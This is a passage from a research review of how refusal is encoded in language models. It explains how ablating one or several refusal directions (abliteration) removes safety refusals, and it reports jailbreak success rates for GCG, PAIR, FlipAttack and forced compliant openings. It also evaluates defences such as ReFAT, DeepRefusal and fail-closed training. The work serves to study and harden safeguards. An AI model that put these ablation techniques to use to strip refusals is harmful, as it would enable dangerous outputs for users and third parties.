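Refusal is also spread across layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating each layer's own difference in means removes refusal about as well even when the layer with the most effective direction is left out, so no single layer is necessary. Neighbouring layers mostly hold copies of the same signal rather than independent backups, because the residual stream carries it forward from layer to layer. Pan and colleagues found that, in most layers, each main direction comes mainly from its counterpart in the layer before. Wollschläger and colleagues found no benefit in ablating differences in means from several layers together. Copies may protect refusal against an edit to one layer, but the usual attack ablates at every layer.

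Other experiments test which parts of the network produce or respond to the signal. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) searches four models for the smallest set of components that reproduces the effect of steering. Between 28% and 48% of the components were enough for 88% to 101% of the full effect. Steering with only the remaining components gave an attack success rate of 1.6% in Gemma 2 2B and 3.3% in Phi-4-mini, but 17.8% in Mistral Small 3.2 and 34.6% in Qwen3-4B. The last two results are a modest sign of redundancy. Some refusal signal evidently exists outside the main set in those models, although it took many more components to produce this weaker effect.

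*Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) compares two methods of choosing the 1% of a model to edit in order to install refusal. The two selections shared only 3% to 6% of their combined members, against 0.5% for a random selection, yet both edits worked in all four models. The paper calls this redundancy, but the result shows only that there are many ways to install refusal, each sufficient on its own. It doesn't show whether a model that already refuses would continue to do so after losing one of them.

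A refusal direction can also be spread across several features when most of them have little effect on behaviour. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares questions that a small model declined with ones it answered wrongly. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary (here, 50 out of 32,768). Several features made up the refusal direction, but only one caused the refusal, by producing its opening word ("As"). Counting the features would therefore overstate how hard the refusal is to remove, because removing that one feature would be enough.

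### Backups that appear after damage

Some backups may not be detectable until another component fails. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes self-repair in language models, in which later components change their output to compensate when researchers remove an earlier one. Previous work on GPT-2 Small had found a similar effect and called the replacements "backup heads". Ranking components by how much damage their removal does can therefore give a misleading picture of the intact network.

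*Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) identified "hydra" features for refusal. According to the summary in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, these features stay dormant until earlier features are suppressed. This is redundancy, but none of the counts based on recorded activations would detect it, because a dormant feature adds nothing to the activations of an intact model.

Self-repair helps against ablation only if it uses a direction other than r̂. The usual attack ablates r̂ at every layer, so a later layer has to write the refusal signal along another direction, and the layers after it have to respond to the signal in that direction. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* mentions self-repair as a possible reason some newer models keep more refusal after an edit, but does not measure it.

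### Do larger or reasoning models use more directions?

*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* provides the most direct evidence. It removes one, three and then five directions from the weights of five models. The edit removes the first direction completely and the later ones partly, according to their estimated importance. Unlike Qwen2.5-7B, the Qwen3 models reason in writing before they answer. The figures are attack success rates on harmful requests.

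| Model | Unedited | 1 direction | 3 directions | 5 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 77% | 75% | 96% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

In Qwen3-8B, refusal mostly survives the removal of one direction but mostly disappears after the removal of three, as we would expect if the directions back each other up. Removing up to ten random directions left the refusal rate unchanged, so general damage to the model does not explain the loss. Removing only the later directions and keeping the first was much less effective at reducing refusal, so the directions do not contribute equally.

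But an error in estimating the first direction could produce the same pattern. Suppose a harmful prompt shifts the activation by 10 along a single true direction, and the estimate has a cosine of 0.8 with it. Ablating the estimate leaves a component of 10 − 10 × 0.8² = 3.6 along the true direction, which may be enough for a refusal. Ablating a second direction that covers the error then removes the rest, so refusal appears to need two directions when it has only one. On Qwen3-8B, the difference in means (7%) did about as badly as a single direction from gradient search (23%), which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it. In Qwen3-14B, refusal may use many more directions, or all the methods may have failed to find the right one.

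Model size alone doesn't explain well why some models withstand ablation better than others. In the experiments of Wollschläger and colleagues, ablating one direction made Qwen2.5-14B comply with about 76% of harmful requests, and the 2024 study covered models of up to 72 billion parameters. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cites a study of 24 open models in which susceptibility varied between models but did not depend on size. Larger Qwen2.5 models do have cones that hold up better as dimensions are added, perhaps because their activations have more dimensions (5,120 at 14 billion parameters, 1,536 at 1.5 billion). But as the threshold example shows, a larger cone doesn't mean an attacker has to remove more directions.

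Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B fit the idea that reasoning models use more directions, but the idea rests on very few models, and Qwen3-8B differs from Qwen2.5-7B in training generation as well as in reasoning. The directions come from activations at the end of the prompt, and a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it settles on an answer, so a direction estimated before the reasoning starts may be the wrong one to remove. The results justify testing more reasoning models but are too weak to support a general rule.

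### Which property each study measured

| Study | Spread | Sufficiency | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wollschläger and colleagues | Yes, up to five dimensions | Yes, by steering | Little: removing one direction usually works |
| Pan and colleagues | Yes, with distinct roles | Not tested by steering | None for the dominant direction |
| *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* | Yes, across kinds of request | Yes, for all 11 directions | None clear for safety refusals |
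| *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* | Yes, across components | Yes, for a minority of components | Weak signs in two of four models |
| *Faithfulness to Refusal* | Yes, across weights | Yes, for nearly separate sets | Not tested |
| *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* | Yes | Clear only for the first direction | Suggestive in Qwen3-8B |

The evidence for spread is strong and the evidence for sufficiency is nearly as strong, but neither property predicts how many directions an attacker has to remove. That depends on redundancy, for which there is little evidence. In most of the ordinary chat models of up to 14 billion parameters described here, removing one well-chosen direction ends most refusals. Coalson and Hong also found that ordinary models fail when one direction is removed. Spread may still matter for fine-tuning and rounding,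 which change many directions slightly, but their effect also depends on how far the total is above the threshold. In the threshold example, a 20% loss in every component lowers the total from 10 to 8, which ends refusal if the threshold is 9 but not if it is 3.

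## Removing one direction: does rank predict the damage?

Removing one direction can eliminate at most 1/sr(M) of the activation shift, where sr(M) is the stable rank. Only experiments can show whether stable rank also predicts how many refusals the model loses. Labunets ran the most direct ones, on the chat version of OLMo-2 with 1 billion parameters. These experiments start from the theory that refusal becomes concentrated because refusals tend to begin with the same word.

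### Why similar refusals produce parallel gradients

Labunets considers only the first token of each refusal in the training data. This token, r, is often a whole word such as "I". Let h be the last layer's activation just before the reply. The model has a vector w_k for every token k in its vocabulary. It scores each token by w_k·h plus a constant b_k, then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(w_k·h + b_k) / Σ_j exp(w_j·h + b_j)

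The training loss is −log p_r, which is small when the model already expects r. Written out, it has two terms:

loss = −(w_r·h + b_r) + log Σ_j exp(w_j·h + b_j)

Differentiating with respect to h gives −w_r from the first term. The second gives the average of all the token vectors, each weighted by its probability:

gradient = −w_r + Σ_j p_j w_j

Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes h towards the vector of the refusal's first token and away from the average vector of the tokens the model currently predicts.

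If every refusal begins with "I", w_r is the same for every prompt. The second term can vary, but it varies little if the model was about to open most of its replies in the same way. The gradients for different prompts, such as one about explosives and one about fraud, are then nearly parallel.

To measure the variety of the openings, Labunets builds a matrix E with one row for each training example and one column for each token. A row has a 1 in the column of its refusal's first token and 0 everywhere else. If f is the share of refusals that begin with a given token, then

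sr(E) = 1 / max f

The columns of E are perpendicular because each refusal has only one first token. The squared length of a column is the number of refusals that begin with its token, so these counts are the squared singular values. They add up to N, the number of refusals, and the largest is N × max f. Dividing the sum by the largest gives 1/max f.

If 80 refusals all begin with "I", the stable rank of E is 1. If they are split evenly among 16 openings, it is 16. But if 40 begin with "I" and the other 40 each have a unique opening, it is only 2, despite the 41 openings. A developer who wants a high stable rank has to make the most common opening rarer, and adding a few unusual refusals to the training data does very little.

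The gradients can have a much lower stable rank than E because they also contain the second term. Suppose the model is about to begin every reply with "Sure", and the token vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Each training step then pushes h along w_r − w_Sure. Pushes towards different refusal openings overlap because they all move h away from "Sure". For m equally common openings, the stable rank of the pushes is 2m/(m + 1). This is 1 for one opening, 1.6 for four and 1.88 for sixteen, and it never reaches 2.

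The real model shows a similar levelling-off. Labunets took 80 harmful prompts and paired each with a refusal drawn at random from a pool of 1 to 16 short phrases with different first tokens. As the pool grew, the stable rank of the last-layer gradients rose but soon levelled off, because the model's predictions stayed the same. Backpropagation to layer 7 increased the stable rank again, by a factor of 2.27 on average. The gradients are therefore more varied at layer 7, the first layer where ablation works well in this model, than at the last layer.

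### Do these gradients create the refusal direction?

A training step changes the activations only indirectly, by changing the weights. To see how the activations move, Labunets applied one very small training step for each of 60 prompts, recorded the change in the activation and undid the step. Steps towards a refusal moved the activations along the refusal direction on average, while steps towards a compliant reply or random English words moved them the opposite way. The stable rank of these changes was close to that of M.

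The strongest axis of the changes matched the refusal direction only partially, with an average absolute cosine of 0.56 at layer 7. The smaller axes overlapped with those of M about as much when the target was random words as when it was a refusal, so they probably reflect the prompts more than refusal training. Because the model had already finished its training before the experiment, the result shows what further refusal training would do to it and is only indirect evidence about where the existing direction came from.

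### One model, nine sets of prompts

Labunets then tested whether ablation is less effective when stable rank is higher, first without changing the model. The prompts came from WildJailbreak, a data set of harmful requests with replies. Labunets selected nine sets of 80 prompts that the model refused, choosing them so that the number of different first tokens in the data set's replies ranged from 1 to 16 across the sets. For each set, Labunets computed the difference in means, ablated it and scored the model's new replies.

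Sets with more openings had a higher stable rank in the middle and late layers. Ablation raised harmfulness less in the sets with higher stable rank, and it reduced refusals slightly less. The trend was clearer for harmfulness.

This is weak evidence about training, because the model was the same for all nine sets and only the prompts differed. The model's own refusals of these prompts had openings that varied much less than those of the replies in the data set. Sets with more varied replies may also have prompts that vary more in subject and wording, which would raise the stable rank by itself.

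The result is also weak evidence of how safe the model is from a sensible attacker, who can choose which prompts to estimate the direction from. Labunets tested each direction on the same 80 prompts used to estimate it. That normally favours the attacker, but a direction from the most uniform set might have worked just as well on the other eight sets, and Labunets did not test whether directions work on new prompts.

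### Training the model on varied refusals

The second experiment is much better because it changes the training and keeps the prompts fixed. Labunets took 40 harmless chemistry questions that the model did not originally refuse and gave each one a refusal as its target reply. Labunets made five versions of this data, in which the refusals had 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens, all about equally common, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each.

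Because a copy that refuses more questions has more refusals to lose, Labunets compared the copies at the first checkpoint (a saved state of the model during training) where the refusal rate reached 0.6. With more openings, the stable rank of M was higher, mostly in the middle and late layers, and ablating the difference in means from layer 8 removed fewer refusals.

For 8 and 16 openings, Labunets also measured the effect of ablation throughout training. The largest drop in the refusal rate was 0.55 with 8 openings (22 of 40 questions) and 0.375 with 16 (15 of 40). The difference is in the predicted direction but is only seven questions. If the two copies were equally vulnerable, a gap this large would still occur by chance more than one time in ten. The agreement across all five versions makes chance a less likely explanation, though Labunets reports no repeat runs with different random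 seeds.

The damage depended on the stage of training as well as the openings. In both copies, ablation did the most damage around the time the refusal rate first peaked, and less as training went on. Two models can both refuse 60% of questions but by different margins, so matching the copies' refusal rates doesn't match their margins. The copies needed different numbers of training steps to reach 60%, so some of the difference between them may come from the amount of training.

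The copies also started from OLMo-2's chat version, which already refuses harmful requests, so fine-tuning may have done little more than connect chemistry questions to an existing refusal mechanism. More varied openings might make that connection less direct, which would weaken the attack without making refusal of harmful requests more robust. Testing this would require varying the openings when a model is first trained to refuse.

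All of this concerns one small model and attacks on one direction. Labunets excluded attacks with several directions and thinks varied refusals are unlikely to be a complete defence. The theory covers only the first token. Refusals that open differently may still continue similarly ("can't help with that"), and the loss on those later tokens could pull activations back towards a common direction.

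### Same stable rank, different damage

The strongest evidence against stable rank as a predictor comes from the same paper. The Allen Institute for AI has released its OLMo-2 model at five stages of training. The first is the base model. The second adds supervised training on example conversations, and the third adds direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse replies. The last two come after reinforcement learning. Labunets estimated and ablated a refusal direction at each stage, using 60 harmful prompts.

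The base model hardly refused anything, so ablation had almost no refusals to remove. The other four checkpoints refused nearly all the prompts. Ablation removed far fewer refusals from the supervised checkpoint than from the three later ones, yet its stable rank was nearly the same as theirs across the layers.

These checkpoints have the same architecture and Labunets used the same prompts for all of them, which should make it easier for stable rank to predict the damage. A badly estimated direction probably doesn't explain the result, because the supervised checkpoint's direction was closely aligned with the final model's. The supervised checkpoint may refuse by a wider margin, like the low-threshold model in the earlier example, or it may have a second route to refusal that later training weakened. Labunets tested neither explanation and regards the comparison as descriptive, because the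 stages differ in data, objective and length of training.

Lan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, also found large changes in robustness without a change in dimension, but for attacks made through the prompt. They fine-tuned one copy of Mistral 7B on ordinary conversations and another to refuse attack prompts that a search program kept updating. A fixed set of attacks succeeded between 50% and 59% of the time on the first copy. On the second, the success rate was 0% after 50 and 100 training steps and 25% after 500. When the researchers generated fresh attacks for each checkpoint, the success rate on the second copy reached 61% by step 500. Throughout, a measure they call effective rank stayed near 1.24.

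This is good evidence that adversarial training can make a model resist prompt attacks without adding dimensions. It is weaker evidence about ablation, and the early robustness was not useful, because after 50 steps the model refused every safe prompt in one test and gave no useful answer to any of 60 harmless prompts in another. The effective rank would also miss variation between prompts, which is the spread that matters here, because each row in Lan and colleagues' matrix is a difference in means for one layer and token position, which averages that variation out. Model B from the five-axis example has a stable rank of 5 but would have a rank of 1 by this method.

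### Three versions of Llama 2

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, compared the original chat version of Llama 2 7B with two that had extra training against disturbances. Latent adversarial training disturbs the activations inside the model. Let f be the layers before the disturbance and g the layers after it, with weights θ. For a prompt x and a desired reply y, the training solves

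minimise over θ: the sum over examples of max loss(g(f(x) + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The maximum is over the disturbance δ, whose length can be at most ε. Each training step first searches for the disturbance that makes the model's reply worst, then adjusts the weights so that the model replies well despite it. This study applied the disturbance to the residual stream at the fourth layer. Embedding-space adversarial training instead disturbs the vectors that represent the input tokens, before any layer has processed them.

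Abbas and colleagues expected the disturbances to spread refusal over more directions. To check, they took 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, subtracted the activations within each pair at layer 14, and split the differences into singular components. They also ablated refusal directions at every layer and counted how many of 520 harmful requests each model still refused. If they did not centre the differences first, the stable rank is 1 divided by the first component's share of the variance.

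| | Original | Embedding-space training | Latent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance in the first component | 49.4% | 43.8% | 54% |
| Variance in the first two | 54.2% | 48.6% | 74% |
| Stable rank | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Refusal after ablating the model's own direction | 20.4% | 38.1% | 16.9% |
| Refusal after ablating the latent-trained model's direction | 10.8% | 13.7% | 16.9% |

Latent training concentrated refusal instead of spreading it. When the researchers attacked each model with its own difference in means, models with higher stable rank kept more refusal, as the theory predicts. But with only three models, this order would occur by chance one time in six. The 95% intervals for the original model (16.9% to 23.9%) and the latent-trained one (13.7% to 20.1%) also overlap, so the order of these two is uncertain. The remaining evidence is that one model with a slightly higher stable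 rank kept nearly twice as much refusal as the original. The difference in stable rank, between 2.0 and 2.3, seems too small to explain that.

The last row of the table further undermines the prediction. The embedding-trained model kept 38.1% of its refusals when Abbas and colleagues ablated its own direction, 24.0% when they used the original model's direction, and 13.7% when they used the latent-trained model's. Its refusal therefore seemed hard to remove with one direction only because its own difference in means was a poor choice. With the most effective direction tested, the latent-trained model kept the most refusal of the three, although it has the lowest stable rank.

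This suggests that a higher stable rank may protect a model by making the usual estimate less accurate. That protection is much weaker than redundancy, because it disappears as soon as the attacker finds a better direction. A systematic error is a more likely cause of the poor estimates than sampling noise. The harmful and harmless instructions came from different data sets, so their average difference also contains differences in topic and style. About half of the squared length in the original model's differences lies outside the first component, and averaging over 100 pairs would shrink random variation of that size to about 1% of the signal, which is too little to explain the poor estimates on its own.

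Labunets' fine-tuning experiment has the same weakness. It attacked each copy only with its own difference-in-means direction. The copies trained on more varied refusals may therefore have had more robust refusal, or the estimate of their refusal direction may only have been less accurate. Attacking every copy with a direction found by gradient search, or with the directions from the other copies, would help distinguish these explanations.

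### Comparisons across more models

*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether safety measures in the first round of training survive ablation. The study used versions of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The developers of these versions had combined several measures, including keeping only text that a classifier rated safe and rewriting unsafe text as educational or cautionary material. Some versions were also trained on text with labels that marked harmful content, on example refusals, or on both.

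The researchers gave each model 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts before and after removing one direction. The version trained on filtered and rewritten text refused more harmful prompts than any other before the edit, but complied with many of them afterwards. Adding labels or example refusals reduced the loss of refusal, and the version with all the measures lost the least. Among ordinary open models, Llama 3.3 lost the most refusal and Qwen3-14B lost none, which fits the earlier finding that removing one direction has little effect on Qwen3-14B.

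Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that the combined measures spread safety cues across the model's activations. They did not measure rank, so this is an interpretation. The result could equally be explained by the combined version refusing by a wider margin. They also used 50 prompts and gave no error bars, so small differences between versions mean little.

The method raises a more serious doubt. According to the paper, the researchers subtracted each group's own average from its activations, pooled the groups and removed the strongest remaining direction. Subtracting both averages removes the difference in means, so the strongest remaining direction is the main variation within the groups, which may overlap with refusal in some models and not in others. If the code matches this description, a model may have kept refusing only because the method missed its refusal direction.

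In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, the study of 24 open models mentioned earlier, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) found that the type of safety training predicted the loss of refusal better than model size did. Models trained by direct preference optimisation lost the most. The researchers suspect that the complexity of each model's refusal representation explains the differences, but they did not measure its rank either. OLMo-2 also became more vulnerable after direct preference optimisation, but its stable rank hardly changed, which is a reason to doubt that rank explains the pattern. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* compares five pairs of older and newer models, and the newer model was not always more resistant.

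## Training refusal to use more directions

Varying the first word of refusals seemed to make OLMo-2's refusal somewhat harder to ablate, while latent adversarial training concentrated Llama 2's refusal instead of spreading it. Other researchers have trained models specifically to keep refusing after ablation, by lengthening the refusals in the training data, removing the refusal direction during training, or removing one direction after another so that the model had to learn replacements. All of these methods reduce the damage from removing a single direction, but it is much less clear that they do so by adding directions.

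### Longer refusals

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025), Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues suspected that ordinary refusals are easy to remove because they are short and alike. They collected 4,289 harmful prompts and had GPT-4o answer each with a neutral overview of the topic, a refusal and a short ethical explanation. They added 5,711 harmless instructions with ordinary answers and fine-tuned three chat models on the mixture.

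To attack a model, they estimated a difference in means at every layer and token position and used each one to edit the weights. They kept the edit that removed the most refusals while leaving more than 70% of replies coherent. The table gives the results on 550 harmful questions and the scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Refusal before attack | Refusal after | Coherent replies after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
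|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, original | 100% | 20.7% | 100% | 47.5% | 46.8% |
| Llama-2-7B, longer refusals | 100% | 92.7% | 89.1% | 46.4% | 41.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, original | 93.1% | 15.1% | 100% | 65.6% | 64.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, longer refusals | 100% | 90.9% | 98.7% | 65.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, original | 93.8% | 13.6% | 100% | 60.9% | 59.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, longer refusals | 100% | 96.7% | 96.2% | 59.6% | 54.4% |

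The training lowered MMLU scores by only about one point, and every reply was still coherent before the attack. The attack caused the loss of coherence, and it damaged the retrained models more than the originals.

Abu Shairah and colleagues conclude that longer refusals spread the safety signal over several dimensions, but they inferred this without counting dimensions. Their geometric evidence is the distance between the average harmful and average harmless activations at the end of the network. Ablation shrank this distance by 38% in the original Qwen2.5-1.5B and by 13% in the retrained version. The smaller reduction would also occur if refusal still used one direction and the attack had estimated it badly.

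They also take the loss of coherence as a sign that refusal has become entangled with the model's other functions. That may be right, but removing a badly chosen direction can damage a model too. Incoherent replies also inflate the refusal score, because the judge only checked whether a reply was safe. This can't explain the main result. Even if every incoherent reply from the retrained Llama-2 counted as a refusal, the model would still have refused about 82% of the questions.

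The position of the refusal is a more serious problem. The retrained models write a neutral overview before refusing, but the attack estimates the refusal direction from activations just before the reply begins. At that point harmful and harmless prompts may both call for an explanation, so their activations would differ less. Two of the three models fit this account. Before any attack, the distance between the two groups was smaller after retraining in Llama-2 (75, down from 112) and Qwen2.5-3B (80, down from 101), but it hardly changed in Qwen2.5-1.5B. An attacker who estimated the direction from activations in the middle of the reply might do much better.

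More directions could still plausibly explain part of the benefit. An overview of email fraud opens differently from one about shoplifting, and under Labunets' theory this variety should raise the stable rank. But the new data changed the openings, the length and the position of the refusal at once. The study also didn't include a model trained on short refusals to the same prompts, so some of the benefit may come from the extra refusal training alone.

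### Training with the refusal direction removed

A more direct approach is to train the model to refuse while its refusal direction is ablated. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) introduced this method, ReFAT, in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, mainly as a defence against jailbreak prompts. They had found that four kinds of successful jailbreak shift activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction. When they reset the component along that direction to its usual value for harmful requests, most of the jailbreaks stopped working. Ablation could therefore stand in for jailbreaks during training, without a compute-intensive search for attack prompts.

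For each harmful prompt, ReFAT removes the direction with probability one half:

loss = −½ log p(refusal, direction removed) − ½ log p(refusal, direction intact) − log p(helpful answer)

The last term uses harmless prompts and never removes the direction. The model's activations change as it learns, so Yu and colleagues recomputed the direction every four training steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts.

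They then attacked the trained models by setting the component along each model's own refusal direction to its average on harmless prompts. The attack succeeded 10.4% of the time on Llama-3 8B, down from 53.3% on the original model, and 18.8% on Gemma 7B, down from 92.8%. Training on the same refusals without ablation left the success rates at 50.8% and 44.2%. Over-refusal and general knowledge hardly changed. Some prompts still worked when they came from GCG, a program that searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply. These prompts often pushed the reply into Italian or slang. Yu and colleagues had estimated the refusal direction from prompts that did not cover such language.

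*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method called DeepRefusal. It estimates one refusal direction before training and keeps it fixed. During training, it selects each layer with probability p, then ablates the direction from each token in the selected layers with probability p. At p = 0.5, the direction is removed from a given token at a given layer a quarter of the time. The model is also trained to refuse after the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, so that it can still refuse when an attacker forces the opening of its response.

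In Llama-3 8B, ablation succeeded 73.5% of the time after training with p = 0.3, but only 3.3% with p = 0.5. When ablation is rare during training, later layers can probably write the same direction again, so refusal doesn't require another one. More frequent ablation also increased over-refusal, from 20.0% without ablation to 28.5% at p = 0.5 and 49.5% at p = 1.

Neither study counted the directions that refusal used before and after training. The training objective doesn't require many, because a model can satisfy it by learning one more way to refuse or by strengthening whatever part of the refusal signal the estimate misses. Training under ablation may also just connect harmful requests to refusal directions that the model already had, such as those that *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* identifies for requests unrelated to safety.

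One of Xie and colleagues' results suggests that DeepRefusal training may have moved the refusal direction in Llama-2 7B rather than added a backup. After training, removing the original model's direction no longer led to any harmful replies, but removing a direction estimated from the trained model succeeded 36.9% of the time. The old direction evidently could not make up for the loss of the new one. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) object more generally in *INSEP* that these defences leave harmful and harmless activations easy to tell apart, so an attacker can estimate a new direction.

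ReFAT's results are also hard to reproduce. When Xie and colleagues recomputed the direction during training as ReFAT does, ablation still succeeded 75.8% of the time on Llama-3 8B. They found that the recomputed direction was unstable and often failed to control refusal.

### Removing every direction found so far

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, try to build redundancy into refusal. In engineering, a fail-closed system denies access when part of it breaks. They train a model in ten rounds. In each round, they find a direction that controls refusal in the current model, add it to a list, and train the model to refuse with every direction on the list removed.

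To find the direction r_k in round k, Coalson and Hong start from the difference in means and improve it with the gradient search that Wollschläger and colleagues developed. The new direction must not be a combination of the earlier ones, but this requires only that a part of length 10⁻⁵ remains after subtracting everything the earlier directions can account for. Two directions less than a thousandth of a degree apart could pass, so the training has to make the directions substantially different. If the model has learned to refuse without r₁, removing r₁ no longer ends refusal, and the search has to find a different direction.

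The next step removes all the directions on the list together. The directions aren't at right angles, so subtracting the component along each one separately wouldn't fully remove them. For example, if r₁ = (1, 0, 0), r₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the activation is h = (2, 1, 3), the component of h along each direction is 2. Subtracting 2r₁ and 2r₂ gives (−1.2, −0.6, 3), which still has components along both directions because the subtraction counted their overlap twice.

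A standard procedure called QR decomposition avoids this. It keeps q₁ = r₁, removes from r₂ the part that lies along q₁, and scales the rest to length one, which gives q₂ = (0, 1, 0). These vectors form the columns of a matrix Q, which goes into the earlier formula for removing several directions:

h′ = h − Q Qᵀ h = (I − Q Qᵀ) h

where I is the identity matrix. In the example, QQᵀh = (2, 1, 0), so h′ = (0, 0, 3). Nothing remains along r₁, r₂ or any combination of them. Coalson and Hong apply this at every layer and every token while the model processes harmful prompts.

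Then they train the model with two losses. For a harmful prompt x and a refusal y made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the safety loss is

L_safe = −Σ_t log p(y_t | x, earlier tokens of y, with r₁ to r_k removed)

This is the usual training loss, computed under ablation. For a harmless prompt with a helpful reply, the utility loss is

L_util = Σ_t KL(original model's prediction at token t ‖ current model's prediction at token t)

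KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to every possible next token and grows as those probabilities move apart. This loss involves no ablation. The total loss is L_safe + λL_util, with λ = 1. With λ = 0, Gemma-2 2B complied with only 40.8% of harmless prompts.

The data consist of 5,000 harmful prompts, 4,500 ordinary instructions and 200 harmless questions that sound dangerous. The model being trained wrote nearly all the target replies before training began, and a keyword filter discarded those of the wrong kind. Training on another model's replies would also teach that model's style. On Gemma-2 2B, training on the model's own replies led to 47% fewer successful jailbreaks than training on ready-made ones.

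Unlike ReFAT, the method never trains the model to refuse with all its directions intact. It relies on the model keeping its existing ability to do so. All five trained models refused every harmful request in the test set when they were not under attack.

### Results against jailbreaks

Coalson and Hong tested five chat models of 2 to 14 billion parameters against six kinds of jailbreak, including GCG, prompts that another language model rewrote repeatedly (PAIR), persuasive rewordings, and requests with the word order reversed (FlipAttack). For each model, they kept the version from the ten rounds that best resisted jailbreaks on 50 separate prompts. The table gives averages over the five models, or over four for ablation. For ablation, they removed one direction estimated from the trained model itself, using either the difference in means or gradient search.

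| Extra training | Successful jailbreaks | Successful ablation | Compliance with harmless prompts that sound dangerous | Accuracy on general tests | Conversation score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 75.4% | 92.4% | 63.4% | 6.6 |
| Refusals after a harmful opening | 11.1% | 12.1% | 58.8% | 55.4% | 4.9 |
| Embedding-space adversarial training | 4.5% | 5.4% | 46.4% | 62.7% | 5.6 |
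| Latent adversarial training | 2.1% | 22.4% | 61.2% | 62.1% | 5.9 |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3% | 11.8% | 59.6% | 62.8% | 5.8 |
| Coalson and Hong's method | 1.6% | 2.5% | 79.6% | 62.9% | 6.3 |

Their method has the lowest rate of successful jailbreaks, but its lead over latent adversarial training is only 0.44 percentage points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.051). Latent adversarial training did better on two of the five models, Gemma-2 9B and Qwen2.5-14B. The significance test accounts for the choice of prompts but not for differences between training runs.

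The clearer advantage is in over-refusal. The 88.5% compliance figure that Coalson and Hong emphasise averages results on ordinary instructions, which nearly all the models follow, and on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Their method lowered compliance on the dangerous-sounding prompts from 92.4% to 79.6%, a substantial drop, but every alternative did worse. The effect varied between models, with compliance falling from 72% to 46% in Llama-2 7B but rising from 94% to 96% in Qwen2.5-14B. This test had only 50 prompts per model, so a difference of a few points means little. Accuracy on general tests fell by about half a point.

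On a newer model, Granite-4.1-8B, jailbreaks succeeded slightly less often after DeepRefusal (0.7%) than after Coalson and Hong's training (1.9%). But after DeepRefusal the model complied with only 38% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, compared with 100% after Coalson and Hong's training.

The method still left models vulnerable to some attacks. Reversing the word order worked 21.5% of the time on Gemma-2 9B. Ordinary jailbreaks succeeded only 0.5% of the time on Llama-3 8B, but when the attacker forced the first words of a compliant answer, the model went on to comply in 83.5% to 87.5% of cases. Any extra routes to refusal this model has do little once its reply has begun compliantly. With up to 7,200 random variations of each request, an attack succeeded on 14% of requests to Llama-2 7B and 12% of requests to Gemma-2 2B, compared with 98% and 82% for the original models.

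Latent adversarial training and Coalson and Hong's method stop jailbreaks about equally well, but ablating one direction succeeds about nine times as often after latent adversarial training. A model can therefore resist jailbreak prompts without much redundancy against ablation. Still, relying on one direction seems to let some jailbreaks succeed. In a version of Gemma-2 9B given only the training on refusals that follow a harmful opening, FlipAttack reduced activity along the refusal direction by 96.4%. Restoring that activity lowered the attack's success rate to zero, while adding a random vector of the same length left it at 80%.

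Ablation success rates for the alternatives differ greatly between studies. For DeepRefusal on Llama-2 7B, Coalson and Hong measured 1.0% with the difference in means, while Xie and colleagues had measured 36.9%. On Llama-3 8B, Coalson and Hong's figure was higher, at 16.0% against 0.2%. For training on refusals after a harmful opening, the results on Llama-3 8B are 2.0% and 77.7%. The studies used different data and prompts, but gaps this large suggest that the details of training matter more than which method is used. Coalson and Hong left out ReFAT because they could not reliably reproduce its results.

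### A control that separates sufficiency from redundancy

In the paper's most informative experiment, Coalson and Hong trained another copy of Llama-3 8B in the same way, except that in each round they removed only the latest direction instead of the whole list. This control model could refuse in round five, for example, by reusing the direction from round two.

To test sufficiency, they added each direction to the activations of 200 harmless prompts. To test redundancy, they removed r₁, then r₁ and r₂, and so on up to all ten directions, and counted how many harmful requests the model answered.

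| Llama-3 8B | Removing the whole list in training | Removing only the latest direction |
|---|---|---|
| Directions that lower compliance below 80% when added | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Directions that lower compliance below 10% when added | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Harmful requests answered with no direction removed | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful requests answered with all ten removed | 1% | 97% |

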